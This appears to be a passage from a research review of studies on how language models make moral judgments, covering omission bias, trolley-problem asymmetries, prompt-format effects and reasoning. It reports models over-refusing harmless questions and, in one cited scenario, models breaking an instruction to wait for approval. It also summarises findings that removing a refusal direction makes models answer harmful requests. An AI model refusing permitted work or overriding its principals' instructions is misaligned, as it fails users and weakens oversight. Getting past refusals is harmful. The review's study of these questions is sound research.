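*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tested omission bias on a larger set of 218 scenarios, each with two versions. In one scenario, for example, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will euthanize it only if the driver says so, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Someone who cares about the outcome should answer yes to one question and no to the other. The researchers counted two "no" answers as omission bias, because the driver does nothing in either case, although the deer suffers in the first and dies quickly in the second.

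The rate of omission bias varied from 6 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent in Gemma 3 12B. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. Llama 3.1's rate fell from 49 percent with 8 billion parameters to 11 percent with 70 billion. Models with low rates could still judge inconsistently. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered yes to both questions in 23 percent of scenarios, which favours acting whatever the result.

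These rates also come from scenarios that the researchers selected to be difficult. They had a language model answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the scenarios in which its answers in at least two of these roles consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models averaged about 30 percent omission bias on the selected scenarios, but 17 percent on a random sample from the full set. This difference would be expected if the bias mostly affects close decisions.

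The test has a weakness that Cheung and colleagues' second study was designed to avoid. In both versions, "no" is the answer that favors inaction, so a model that always answers "no" gets the same score as one that prefers inaction. A third question, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would distinguish the two, because the answer favoring inaction would then be "yes". Without that question, Gemma's 55 percent could reflect a preference for inaction, for the word "no", or for both.

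### Levers, pushes and organs

Many models share the best-known asymmetry in human moral judgment, which is to accept diverting a trolley to save more people but reject pushing a man in front of it for the same purpose. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave both cases to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Perplexity's Sonar. Seven chose to pull the lever that diverts the trolley. Six of those seven chose not to push the man, while Gemini chose to push him on the grounds that the numbers were the same. Mistral declined to choose in either case, even when pressed.

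The six models that changed their answer also changed their reason. DeepSeek's reason for pulling the lever was that more people would survive, and its reason for not pushing was that direct killing is impermissible. Someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect could consistently give both reasons. But the push involves both personal force and harm as a means, so the contrast alone doesn't show which of the two affected the models' answers, or whether the models would also reject using the trapdoor.

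The asymmetry also appears in older models. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used dilemmas from Greene's early work to compare 30 people with two OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Answers from the people and from both models favoured harm more in impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch, than in personal ones, such as the push. The standardised difference was 0.69 in people, 2.23 in davinci-002 and 12.11 in davinci-003. Garcia and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the newer model to give socially accepted answers.

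These figures exaggerate how differently the models treated the two kinds of case. A standardised difference is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. A gap of 20 percentage points gives 0.69 if the spread is 29 points, but 12.1 if the spread is 1.65 points. A model that gives nearly the same answers on every run can therefore have a very large standardised difference even if its gap is no larger than people's.

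In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet about 12 scenarios that Iranian students and other bilingual adults had answered in earlier studies. When the options were to push a man, flip a switch or do nothing, both models chose to flip the switch. Among people, 27 percent chose to push, 34 percent chose the switch and 39 percent chose to do nothing. When the only question was whether to push, both models answered no, as did most people.

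Two of the medical scenarios bear on the distinction between means and side effects. In the ventilator scenario, a hospital director can save five patients by taking a young man off his ventilator, or by sharing it with them so that he slowly loses oxygen. He dies either way. In the intensive care scenario, the director can save five injured people by using the organs of a patient in a permanent coma, which makes the harm a means. The director can instead give the five the hospital's intensive care places, so that an elderly woman who needs one dies as a side effect. The table shows ratings from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral). The averages for people come from the percentages Barabadi and colleagues report.

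| | People | ChatGPT | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the man off the ventilator | 2.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Share his oxygen | 4.4 | 4 | 5 |
| Do nothing (ventilator) | 1.7 | 1 | 2 |
| Use the patient's organs | 4.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Give away the woman's place | 4.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Do nothing (intensive care) | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

ChatGPT's ratings of the ventilator scenario nearly match the human averages. In the intensive care scenario, people on average rated the two ways of saving the five equally, while both models rated taking organs three points lower. This is some evidence for the first prediction, because the models rated a type of act lower than people did although it saved the same number of lives. Raters, or a developer's written rules, might well penalise approval of taking organs without consent. But it also violates medical ethics and law, and the models were trained on a great deal of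 text about both.

The evidence is thin because Barabadi and colleagues report only one answer per model to most questions. In another scenario, both models accepted taking the director's own son off a ventilator to save five patients, although ChatGPT had rated the same act at 2 when the victim was a stranger. The difference may come from the change of victim, from asking for a yes or no instead of a rating, or from chance. Between the older and newer versions of the two models, 82 percent of ChatGPT's choices and 71 percent of Sonnet's stayed the same.

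Both models also rated doing nothing as immoral in most scenarios, which seems to conflict with the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found in related models. The scenarios differed, but so did the answer format. When a model rates inaction on a scale, a tendency to answer "no" can't affect the result. This is another reason to check how much of the omission bias in yes-or-no studies comes from the way the question is asked.

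### How refusals and answer order change an asymmetry

Small changes in format can change a model's verdict even when the words of the dilemma stay the same. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' choices. They also found that the way earlier studies presented the options had biased their results, and concluded that those studies' claims about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld.

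Refusals cause a different problem, which is clearest in Himmelreich's replication of a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*. The original prompt named the trolley problem, contained the question "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no. Himmelreich compared it with other wordings. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers in favor of pulling the lever, then the percentage in favor of the push.

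| | Original question | Scene described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 7 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 92 |
| o3-mini | 100 / 2 | 100 / 71 | 100 / 53 |
| o3 | 86 / 5 | 94 / 43 | 97 / 9 |

With the original question, GPT-4o hardly seemed to distinguish between the lever and the push. But it refused or gave no clear answer in 69 percent of its responses about the lever, which hid a difference of 100 points that appeared when the prompt described the scene. By contrast, o3-mini seemed to distinguish sharply between the two cases, but it had refused to answer 86 percent of the time about the push. When Himmelreich described the scene, the refusals stopped and the difference shrank from 98 points to 29.

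Leaving out the refusals would not solve the problem. Of the few answers o3-mini gave to the original question about pushing, about one in seven approved, compared with 71 percent when the prompt described the scene. Both the prompts a model answers and the verdicts it gives on them may be unrepresentative.

The order of the options can also turn refusals into verdicts. When the original question about pushing ended with "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", o3-mini's refusals fell from 86 to 52 percent and its "no" answers rose from 12 to 46 percent, while approval stayed at 2 percent. A researcher who counted rejections would conclude that the model had become much more deontological, even though the order would seem to make no difference if only approvals were counted.

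But the wordings are not all equivalent. GPT-4o-mini answered that pushing was permissible 92 percent of the time, but almost never answered that the user should push. Someone can consistently think an act is allowed and still advise against it, so this difference alone doesn't show an error. It is more troubling that answers changed depending on whether the prompt named the problem or described it, because the question was otherwise the same.

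The question "Should I?" produced many refusals, but these may not all be cautious responses that reward training favoured. GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 30 percent of its responses on 5 March 2026 and in 14 percent nine days later, with the same prompt and the same version of the model. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model. If so, some refusals come from outside the trained model and are not evidence of what reward taught it.

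### Copying people or learning from reward

Models may also treat the lever and the push differently because they have copied the usual verdicts and reasons from human writing. Neuman and colleagues favour this explanation and think that safety training may have strengthened the effect. The explanation is also simpler than the reward account, which requires raters to have penalised approval of pushing more than approval of lever-pulling.

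Copying can explain the direction of the asymmetry better than its strength. In the surveys that Barabadi and colleagues used, about a third to a half of people would push the man, depending on the language of the question. GPT-4o never approved of pushing him in Himmelreich's tests, though a model that reproduced human opinion in proportion would approve some of the time. Reward training could produce this difference without teaching the model anything new about pushing. If 65 percent of a model's answers reject the push and raters prefer the more common view, training will make that view more common until nearly every answer rejects the push. So verdicts that are more uniform than people's may show that reward had an effect, but not that the verdicts came from reward in the first place.

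The "no" bias is much harder to explain by copying, because people and Llama before chatbot training hardly show it. It is therefore the best evidence so far that chatbot training gives models moral inconsistencies of their own, although supervised fine-tuning could still be the part of that training responsible. The evidence from omission bias is mixed, since people have it too, but it was stronger in the chatbots and absent from the pretrained Llama.

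Comparing the same model before and after reward training would also help show whether reward causes the difference. If the pretrained model, given a suitable prompt, already rejects pushing someone in front of the trolley but accepts pulling the lever, reward is not needed to explain the difference. If the difference is small at first and grows with reward, researchers should check whether it grows only in famous cases or also in new ones that involve pushing, poisoning or taking organs. If it grows only in the famous cases, that would suggest that reward strengthened a memorised answer.

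Another approach would be to use acts that people have never written about. Researchers could invent two devices that cause the same harm and bring the same benefit, and train two copies of a model, penalising one for recommending the first device and the other for recommending the second. They could then put both devices into unfamiliar dilemmas. If each copy still rejected the device it had learned to avoid, even when the prompt made the outcomes equal, this would show that reward can create an asymmetry that human text could not have supplied, though not that reward created the one between the lever and the push.

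An easier way to test whether models copy the opinions in their training text is to vary the language of the prompt. Awad and colleagues found large differences between countries in how many people accept the push in the trolley problem. If models copy those opinions, their verdicts might vary roughly as people's do. The verdicts should vary less if a single set of raters or rules shaped them. A uniform result would still be ambiguous, because a model that learned the problem mostly from English text might give the English verdict in every language.

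## Verdicts that stay the same when the consequences change

The third prediction is that a model's verdict on a familiar act will stay the same when a prompt changes the act's consequences. A rat with a strong habit keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. A model with a comparable habit should keep condemning or recommending an act after the prompt has removed the reason to.

An unchanged verdict isn't enough to show a habit, because the model may have memorised the answer to a famous case or overlooked the change.

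### Famous cases with one detail changed

The easiest way to test the prediction is to change one detail of a well-known dilemma so that it is no longer a dilemma. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024) collects dozens of puzzles altered in this way. In one, a runaway trolley is heading towards five dead people, and pulling a lever would divert it towards one living person, killing them and saving nobody. According to cpldcpu, many models answer as if nothing had changed, because the original puzzles appear so often in their training data. People make similar mistakes when they apply a familiar routine to a problem it doesn't fit, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect.

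Shelly Soffer and colleagues did the same with medical ethics in a 2025 study, described in a press release from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. In a classic case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the researchers' version, the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. The researchers also altered an old riddle in which a surgeon can't operate on an injured boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. Some models still gave the usual answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, when the prompt identified the surgeon as his father. The press release doesn't include the frequency of either mistake.

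These mistakes resemble the rat's, but memorised answers explain them better than stored values for harmful acts do. A model with a strong aversion to killing would refuse to send the trolley towards the living person, which is the right answer in the altered case. The surgeon riddle doesn't ask anyone to choose an act. All three mistakes make sense if the model recognises a famous text and supplies its usual ending. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from reproduced patterns like these. Raters may also have rewarded the usual answers, but the mistakes could occur without that.

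Models from 2026 seem to make far fewer of these mistakes. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026) describes a homemade test of 94 short questions, including altered riddles, which its author gave to two versions of Claude Opus (4.7 and 4.8) and two of GPT (5.4 and 5.5). Each of the six runs got 92 or 93 right. In one mistake, GPT-5.4 advised walking to a car wash 100 metres away, which would leave the car at home. However, *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the blogger chorrocks, reported in the same month that most models still failed a simple test of this sort.

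Even a perfect score on altered riddles would be weak evidence that a model's moral verdicts depend on consequences. Few of the riddles pose moral questions, and a model can also memorise the answers to altered riddles once they are well known.

### New dilemmas and a fact that settles them

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by inventing their own dilemmas. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine recent models on three such dilemmas in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. In one, a prospective customer asks a financial company's AI assistant how the company handles personal data. The company prefers the assistant to link to its online privacy policy, but the customer clearly wants a direct answer, so either choice is defensible.

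The researchers then added facts that made one option better for everyone involved and gave the assistant permission to choose it. Some prompts supplied a legal reason for answering directly. Others revealed that the assistant's internal documents contained errors, so only the link would give the customer correct information. If c is the share of trials in which the model chose the better option, its score is

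P = 2c − 1

A model that always chose the better option would score 1. Each option was better in half the trials, so a model that never changed its verdict would score 0, as would one that chose at random.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered directly when the dilemma was unresolved. It scored 0.43 on the resolved versions, which means it chose the better option 71.5 percent of the time. If it was right whenever a direct answer was better, it must have switched to the link in only 43 percent of the trials where the link was better. In some of the others, it still gave details from the documents after the legal team had reported the errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. This looks much more like the rat's behaviour, because answering directly no longer served the customer or anyone else.

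Mistral Large, GLM 5.1 and Llama 3.3 also had low scores on this scenario, but they had chosen almost at random before the facts were added, so they had no firm preference that could persist. GPT-5.4 chose inconsistently in the unresolved dilemma, but chose the better option every time once the added facts settled it. To recognise a habit, we therefore need to know what the model did both before and after the change.

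A firm preference can still be flexible. In another scenario, the model can stop a chemical leak only by breaking an instruction to wait for approval. Several models made the same choice regardless of the stakes, but changed it when added facts called for a different one. Llama 3.3 was one of them, although it had done badly on the privacy question. A model's tendency to lag in one case is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

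Even Claude's persistence may not be a habit learned from reward. Anthropic may have rewarded open and informative answers, but outsiders don't know how often or in what situations. Libert and colleagues also didn't check separately whether the models understood the added facts.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the nearest counterpart to people's dislike of pretend harm, such as smacking a realistic doll against a table. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program, because the question resembles a request for help with killing. XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024) were early collections of such questions. Both also included harmful requests, because a model that answered everything would never over-refuse.

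Trolley questions are also harmless requests, because the trolley is hypothetical. GPT-4o's refusals in Himmelreich's tests therefore count as over-refusals. The model refused the original lever question outright in 21 percent of its responses, and in 25 percent when the order of "yes" and "no" was reversed, but never when the prompt described the scene in full.

Researchers partly understand what causes refusals inside a model. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that in many open chat models, a single direction in the model's internal activity largely controls refusal. Adding activity in this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones. In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from whether to refuse it.

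A model might refuse a harmless request because it misjudges the request as harmful, in which case the refusal follows from a mistaken prediction. It might also represent the request as harmless and refuse anyway, much as people are reluctant to hit something they know is a doll. Counting refusals can't distinguish these cases, and only the second supports the comparison with habit. Neither case would show whether the model learned the tendency from reward or from imitation.

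### Higher stakes

A less drastic test keeps the harm but varies the stakes. In 2024, Wu, Ren and colleagues gave two such dilemmas to 200 people and three language models in *Resource-rational moral judgment*. In one, a doctor at an urgent care clinic faces a line of ten patients, and the first in line is not the sickest. The patients' symptoms are mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and moderate to severe in the high-stakes version. The table gives average ratings from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

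| | Treat the first in line: low stakes | Treat the first in line: high stakes | Treat someone else: low stakes | Treat someone else: high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

The third model, GPT-3.5, usually failed to give a rating. People preferred to follow the rule when the stakes were low and to break it when they were high. GPT-4's ratings moved in the same direction, but it still preferred to follow the rule when the stakes were high, by 1.7 points instead of 3.6. When Wu and colleagues asked who the doctor should ideally treat first, GPT-4 always chose the first person in line.

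GPT-4's answers fit the prediction of a lag fairly well. Mixtral's are harder to interpret. The researchers kept the difference in severity between the first patient and the sickest one the same in both conditions, so someone who only wanted to help the sickest patient would have made the same choice each time. The study was designed to test whether people put more effort into moral reasoning when more is at stake, so an unchanged verdict doesn't show that a model ignored the consequences.

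In the other dilemma, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to paint his neighbours' front doors blue without asking them. Raising the offer from $50,000 to $5 million increased people's rating for accepting it from 4.4 to 5.3, and GPT-4's from 3.3 to 3.8. GPT-4 rated turning the stranger away at the maximum of 7 in every answer. Mixtral's rating for accepting rose by 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 for people.

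The newer models that Libert and colleagues tested often responded strongly to the stakes. In the third scenario, the model must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96 percent of the time when it cost almost nothing, but only 2 percent of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed their recommendations. GPT-5.4 recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose, but more often again at the highest price. In the chemical leak scenario, every model that wasn't already intervening almost every time intervened more often as the leak became more dangerous.

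One of the study's measures checks whether verdicts move in a consistent direction as the stakes rise. Models scored at least 0.9 out of 1 in 22 of 27 cases. These scores could give too favourable an impression, because a model that ignores the stakes never reverses direction and so also scores 1.

The models' choices also changed when the researchers rephrased the prompt, which should have made no difference. Eight of the nine models changed how often they chose an option by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario, and the largest change was 99 points. A simple habit account would not predict such large changes, because it implies that verdicts move too little.

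### Exceptions to rules

Someone who judges by consequences should also recognize when a rule no longer serves its purpose. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, tested older models on 148 short cases about three rules, one of which was not to cut in line. In the line cases, 5 percent of people thought a traveller whose flight left in three hours could skip to the front, while 88 percent thought a customer with diabetes who urgently needed sugar could.

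The researchers made up another rule, against cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp, and varied the reason for it. Suppose a small child makes a big splash but very little noise. If the rule exists to keep water off paintings beside the pool, the splash defeats that purpose, and only 32 percent of people would allow the jump. If the rule exists to keep the camp quiet, there is little reason to stop the child. A model that had only learned to condemn cannonballing would treat the two cases alike. Because the camp and its rule are invented, the model is also less likely to have been trained on the answer.

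Jin and colleagues compared several language models with their own prompting method, which led a model through considerations people seem to use, such as who benefits from breaking the rule. The method outperformed the other models at predicting people's answers by 6.2 percent on F1, a score lowered by both missed and false exceptions.

Ordinary accuracy could be misleading here. A majority of people allowed an exception in 39 percent of all cases and in 20 percent of those about damaging a neighbour's property. A model whose answer was always to follow the rule would therefore match the majority in 61 percent of all cases and 80 percent of the property cases. Researchers need to report separately how often a model identifies a real exception.

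### A devaluation test for language models

None of these studies controlled what the models had learned to avoid. In a proper devaluation test, researchers would first train an aversion themselves, so that they knew its history. They could make up a name for an emergency valve and write training dilemmas in which opening it saves a building but burns a worker. One copy of a model would lose reward whenever it recommended opening the valve. Another copy would train on the same dilemmas, with equally large rewards that didn't depend on its verdict.

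*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) recommends controls of this kind. The copies start out identical, so a reliable difference between them must come from training. If researchers instead tested an aversion that models already have, such as the aversion to pushing people, they couldn't tell whether it came from reward or from human writing.

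The researchers would then stop training and give both copies new dilemmas. In half of them, opening the valve would still burn a worker. In the others, the worker has gone home and the pipe contains only cool air, so opening the valve would save the building without hurting anyone. The training dilemmas must not include harmless versions, or the first copy could learn when to make an exception. The table uses invented numbers to show how often each copy might reject opening the valve.

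| | Valve burns a worker | Valve hurts nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Copy penalised for recommending the valve | 90% | 40% |
| Copy whose rewards ignored its verdict | 50% | 10% |

Training made the first copy 40 points more likely to reject the valve when it caused harm. When the valve was harmless, a difference of 30 points remained. A simple index of habit is the share of the trained aversion that survives:

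H = (40 − 10) / (90 − 50) = 0.75

If training had only taught the first copy to give more weight to the harm of burning workers, the two copies should agree once nobody can be burnt, and H would be 0. If training had lowered the value of the act of opening the valve, H should be close to 1. H is meaningful only if training produced a clear difference in the first column.

The comparison between copies is essential. Removing the harm lowered the penalised copy's rejections by 50 points and the other copy's by 40. A researcher who looked only at these changes would conclude that the penalised copy was more responsive to consequences, even though it had the habit.

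The same change in the underlying score also moves a percentage less near 0 and 100, so the researchers should choose a harm that the second copy rejects about half the time. They could also calculate the index from the scores in the softmax formula. In this example, training added 2.20 to the score for rejecting the harmful valve and 1.79 to the score for rejecting the harmless one, which gives an index of 0.81.

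An average H of 0.75 could mean that three-quarters of the aversion survives in every dilemma, or that the aversion survives completely in three-quarters of the dilemmas and disappears in the rest. Gillan and colleagues' first experiment found a similar all-or-nothing split between people. The difference between responses for valuable and worthless coins could be as large as 10, and scores clustered around 0 and 10 because most people either carried on responding for the worthless coins as before or stopped. Researchers should therefore report the results for each dilemma.

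A third copy, which Schulz and Scheuber call a told copy, would help separate the effects of training from those of reading about it. The told copy receives the training examples, or a description of the training, in its prompt but doesn't go through the training. If it also rejects the harmless valve, reading about the penalties is enough to produce the effect, and the result is no longer good evidence that reward changed how the model values the act. Researchers should first check on another task that the told copy can use such information.

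### Overlooking the change

A model that overlooks the changed detail isn't acting from habit. Someone who walks to a shop because they haven't heard that it has closed may have planned the trip perfectly well. A planner with outdated information makes the same choice as a habit learner, so misreading alone could produce the numbers in the table. Suppose that the penalised copy misses the change in a share m of its answers and rejects the valve 90 percent of the time in those. If it reads the rest correctly and rejects the valve only 10 percent of the time, like the other copy, then

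0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.4

and m is 0.375. Overlooking the change in three out of eight answers would make H equal 0.75 without any habit.

Gillan and colleagues checked whether people understood which coins had become worthless. After announcing that one container was full, they showed participants ten gold and ten silver coins and gave them four seconds to collect as many as they liked. Participants took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones, so most had clearly understood. Those who did worse on this check were not noticeably more likely to keep paying for worthless coins. In a second experiment with 95 new people, the two were slightly related, but this did not account for the link between planning and giving up the worthless coins.

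The researchers could ask a language model, in a separate prompt, what will happen if someone opens the valve, how likely anyone is to be hurt, and whether there is any other reason not to open it. The question about likelihood matters because, if the valve burned people in every earlier example, the model might reasonably predict that it could still hurt someone. If the model puts the chance of an injury at 20 percent, its verdict against opening the valve could be the result of a calculation. The last question might reveal a rule that the researchers hadn't considered, such as never touching equipment without permission.

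A correct answer in a separate prompt doesn't prove that the model used the information when it gave its verdict. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that eight models identified much the same morally relevant features with or without added irrelevant material. So models can identify the important details when asked to, but they might not identify them when asked only for a verdict. Researchers could ask about the outcome immediately after the verdict, or use probes to check whether the model represents the harmless outcome while it is choosing.

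A model that plans for raters' approval could produce even an H close to 1. The researchers could test this by also telling the model that raters now approve of using the valve when nobody is at risk. A model that plans for approval should then change its verdict, while one with a low stored value for the valve should still reject it.

No published study seems to have run this test on a language model. Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for trained agents that includes a told copy. They also audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. Among moral experiments, Libert and colleagues' comes closest, and their scenarios could become a devaluation test if the preference were trained first and questions were added about what the model has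 understood.

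## How reasoning before answering changes the verdict

The fourth prediction is that a model will respond more to outcomes and less to features such as physical force if it works through the consequences before answering. Researchers can test this by telling an ordinary model to write out its thinking before it decides, or by using a reasoning model, which developers have trained with reward to write out its reasoning before each answer. Many current models let the user switch this reasoning on and off.

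Even if an immediate answer comes from habit and written reasoning works as planning, the account doesn't quite predict that reasoning will make models more utilitarian.

### Average verdicts and sensitivity to outcomes

Suppose a harmful act would save either two people or fifty. The table uses invented numbers to show how often a model might approve of the act when it answers immediately, and two ways reasoning might change that rate.

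| | Saves two | Saves fifty | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 30% | 40% | 35% | 10 points |
| With reasoning, model A | 60% | 70% | 65% | 10 points |
| With reasoning, model B | 10% | 60% | 35% | 50 points |

Reasoning makes model A much more utilitarian on average, but no more responsive to the number of lives saved. Model B's average stays the same, but its verdict now depends heavily on the outcome. Only model B's result supports the prediction. A researcher who tested only the act that saves fifty people would see approval rise in both models and couldn't tell them apart.

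If planning takes over from habit, features of the act should also matter less. The gap in approval between pushing someone and dropping them through a trapdoor should shrink, whether approval of both goes up or down. Most studies have reported average verdicts or classified the reasons that models give, so they provide only indirect evidence for or against this prediction.

### Reasons given before and after a choice

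*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) gave a wide range of models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one of two groups, and the model must choose which to save. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, fitness or social status, so a model might have to choose between one doctor and five criminals.

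After reading roughly 100 responses, the researchers listed 16 kinds of reason. They classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or saving whoever will contribute most to society. They classed the other eight as deontological, such as treating everyone as equal, protecting the vulnerable or choosing at random. Another language model then labelled the reasons in each response. The balance of reasons is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share, so it runs from −1 to 1. For groups of unequal size, the researchers also calculated what proportion of the extra lives the model saved, which would be about 0.5 if it chose at random.

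| | Balance of reasons | Extra lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Decision first, then reasons | 0.230 | 0.641 |
| Reasons first, then decision | 0.052 | 0.792 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that reasoning before a decision tends to favour deontological principles, while explanations given afterwards favour consequentialist ones. The second finding is clear, but the first is true mainly by comparison. About 53 percent of the reasons given before the decision were still consequentialist (a balance of 0.052), compared with 62 percent of those given afterwards. Reasoning before the decision leaned clearly towards deontological reasons only in the dilemmas about gender (−0.143), and it leaned towards consequentialist reasons in those about age (0.364).

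Even so, models mention outcomes less when they reason before a choice than when they explain it afterwards, which is the reverse of what a simple account of habit and planning would suggest. If reasoning before a choice is planning, it should mention outcomes more than an explanation of a choice already made from habit. Cushman argues that people defend habitual judgements by looking for consequences, which can explain why the later explanations mention outcomes but not why reasoning beforehand mentions them less.

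However, models that reasoned first saved more people, as the planning account predicts. The way reasons are classified helps explain how both findings can be true. Suppose a model writes that all lives have equal worth and that five are more than one, and then saves the five criminals. It has given one reason of each kind, so its balance is 0. If it instead saves the doctor because doctors contribute more to society, its balance is 1, although four more people die. Models that appealed to equality more often also tended to save the larger group. Samway and colleagues suspect that when a model has to decide before reasoning, it relies on learned associations with kinds of people and then justifies its choice on consequentialist grounds.

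These dilemmas also lack the conflict that the habit account describes. The model only has to say whom the car should save, and nobody has to push anyone, so there is no obvious reluctance to act that planning would need to overcome.

Samway and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models told to reason first. On average, the reasoning models' balance was 0.16 higher, and the share of extra lives they saved was 13 percentage points higher. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and they varied a good deal between models. A small Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1 saved 87 percent of the extra lives, compared with 58 percent for the ordinary version, while DeepSeek R1 itself differed little from its counterpart.

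### Comparing fast and reasoned answers

*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, compared quick, intuitive answers with explicit reasoning on taboo dilemmas, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI. Models that didn't reason agreed more with human intuitions, while those that reasoned tended to favour consequentialist or rule-based choices, sometimes at the expense of autonomy or privacy. A move towards consequentialist choices fits the fourth prediction, but a move towards rule-based ones doesn't.

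In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 cases from a popular online collection, the Absurd Trolley Problems, and varied the moral outlook the prompt told the model to adopt. Qwen pulled the lever 66 percent of the time with reasoning and 59 percent without it. Gemini's rate also rose by 7 points with reasoning. Each increase amounts to about two more cases out of 27. But pulling the lever doesn't always save more lives in these cases. In one, it kills a stranger instead of the agent's best friend, and in another it kills a criminal instead of a good citizen. The increases might therefore reflect a greater willingness to act rather than more attention to outcomes.

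Reasoning before answering seems to make models more consequentialist in Ding and colleagues' study and less so in Samway and colleagues'. Most of the conflict arises because Ding and colleagues counted the models' choices, while Samway and colleagues' contrary result concerns the reasons models gave. In both studies, models saved more people when they reasoned first. The studies also differ in their models, since developers had trained the reasoning versions of Qwen and Gemini to reason, whereas Samway and colleagues' main result comes largely from ordinary models instructed to do so. When Samway and colleagues looked at reasoning models, they found more consequentialist reasons. Finally, many of their dilemmas had groups of equal size, where counting lives can't settle the choice and a model may naturally appeal to equality or chance. Every model gave more deontological reasons in those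 dilemmas than in the others.

The largest effect on choices appears in Himmelreich's push case. Only the two reasoning models ever approved of the push when the prompt described the scene. But GPT-4o-mini approved most often under another wording, and the four models also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

Madur avoided this problem by switching reasoning on and off in the same five models. The table shows how often this changed a model's majority verdict on the 100 scenarios and how often it changed the ethical framework the model named as its own.

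| | Reasoning tokens per answer | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are probably chance, because verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios varied when Madur repeated a question with the same settings. The models' use of framework labels didn't shift in a common direction either. With reasoning, DeepSeek used the utilitarian label somewhat more often (48 percent instead of 43), GPT-5.5 used both the utilitarian and the deontological label more, and the other three hardly changed. Madur used light reasoning settings, and 33 tokens is only a sentence or two, so Claude's stability is weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning.

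Reasoning made the models agree somewhat more on the 21 scenarios that had divided them. On average, 6.7 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed on a scenario with reasoning, compared with 5.4 without it. The models may have been responding to the same considerations, but they would also agree more if they had all learned the same rule.

Madur's best evidence for the prediction comes from ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in details such as a person's race, religion or occupation. Without reasoning, these details changed DeepSeek's verdict in three sets, and GPT-5.5's and Qwen's in two each. With reasoning, each model was inconsistent in only one set. We would expect this if reasoning made verdicts depend less on irrelevant features. However, the total fell only from seven inconsistencies to three, and some details, such as a criminal record, may be relevant in some cases.

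### Models that deliberate together

Discussion between copies of a model can also change the verdict. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models alone and in groups of two or three copies, which discussed each dilemma for up to six rounds and tried to agree. In personal dilemmas, such as the push, groups rated harming one person to help others as more acceptable than single models did, with about 1.8 times the odds of a higher rating. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch.

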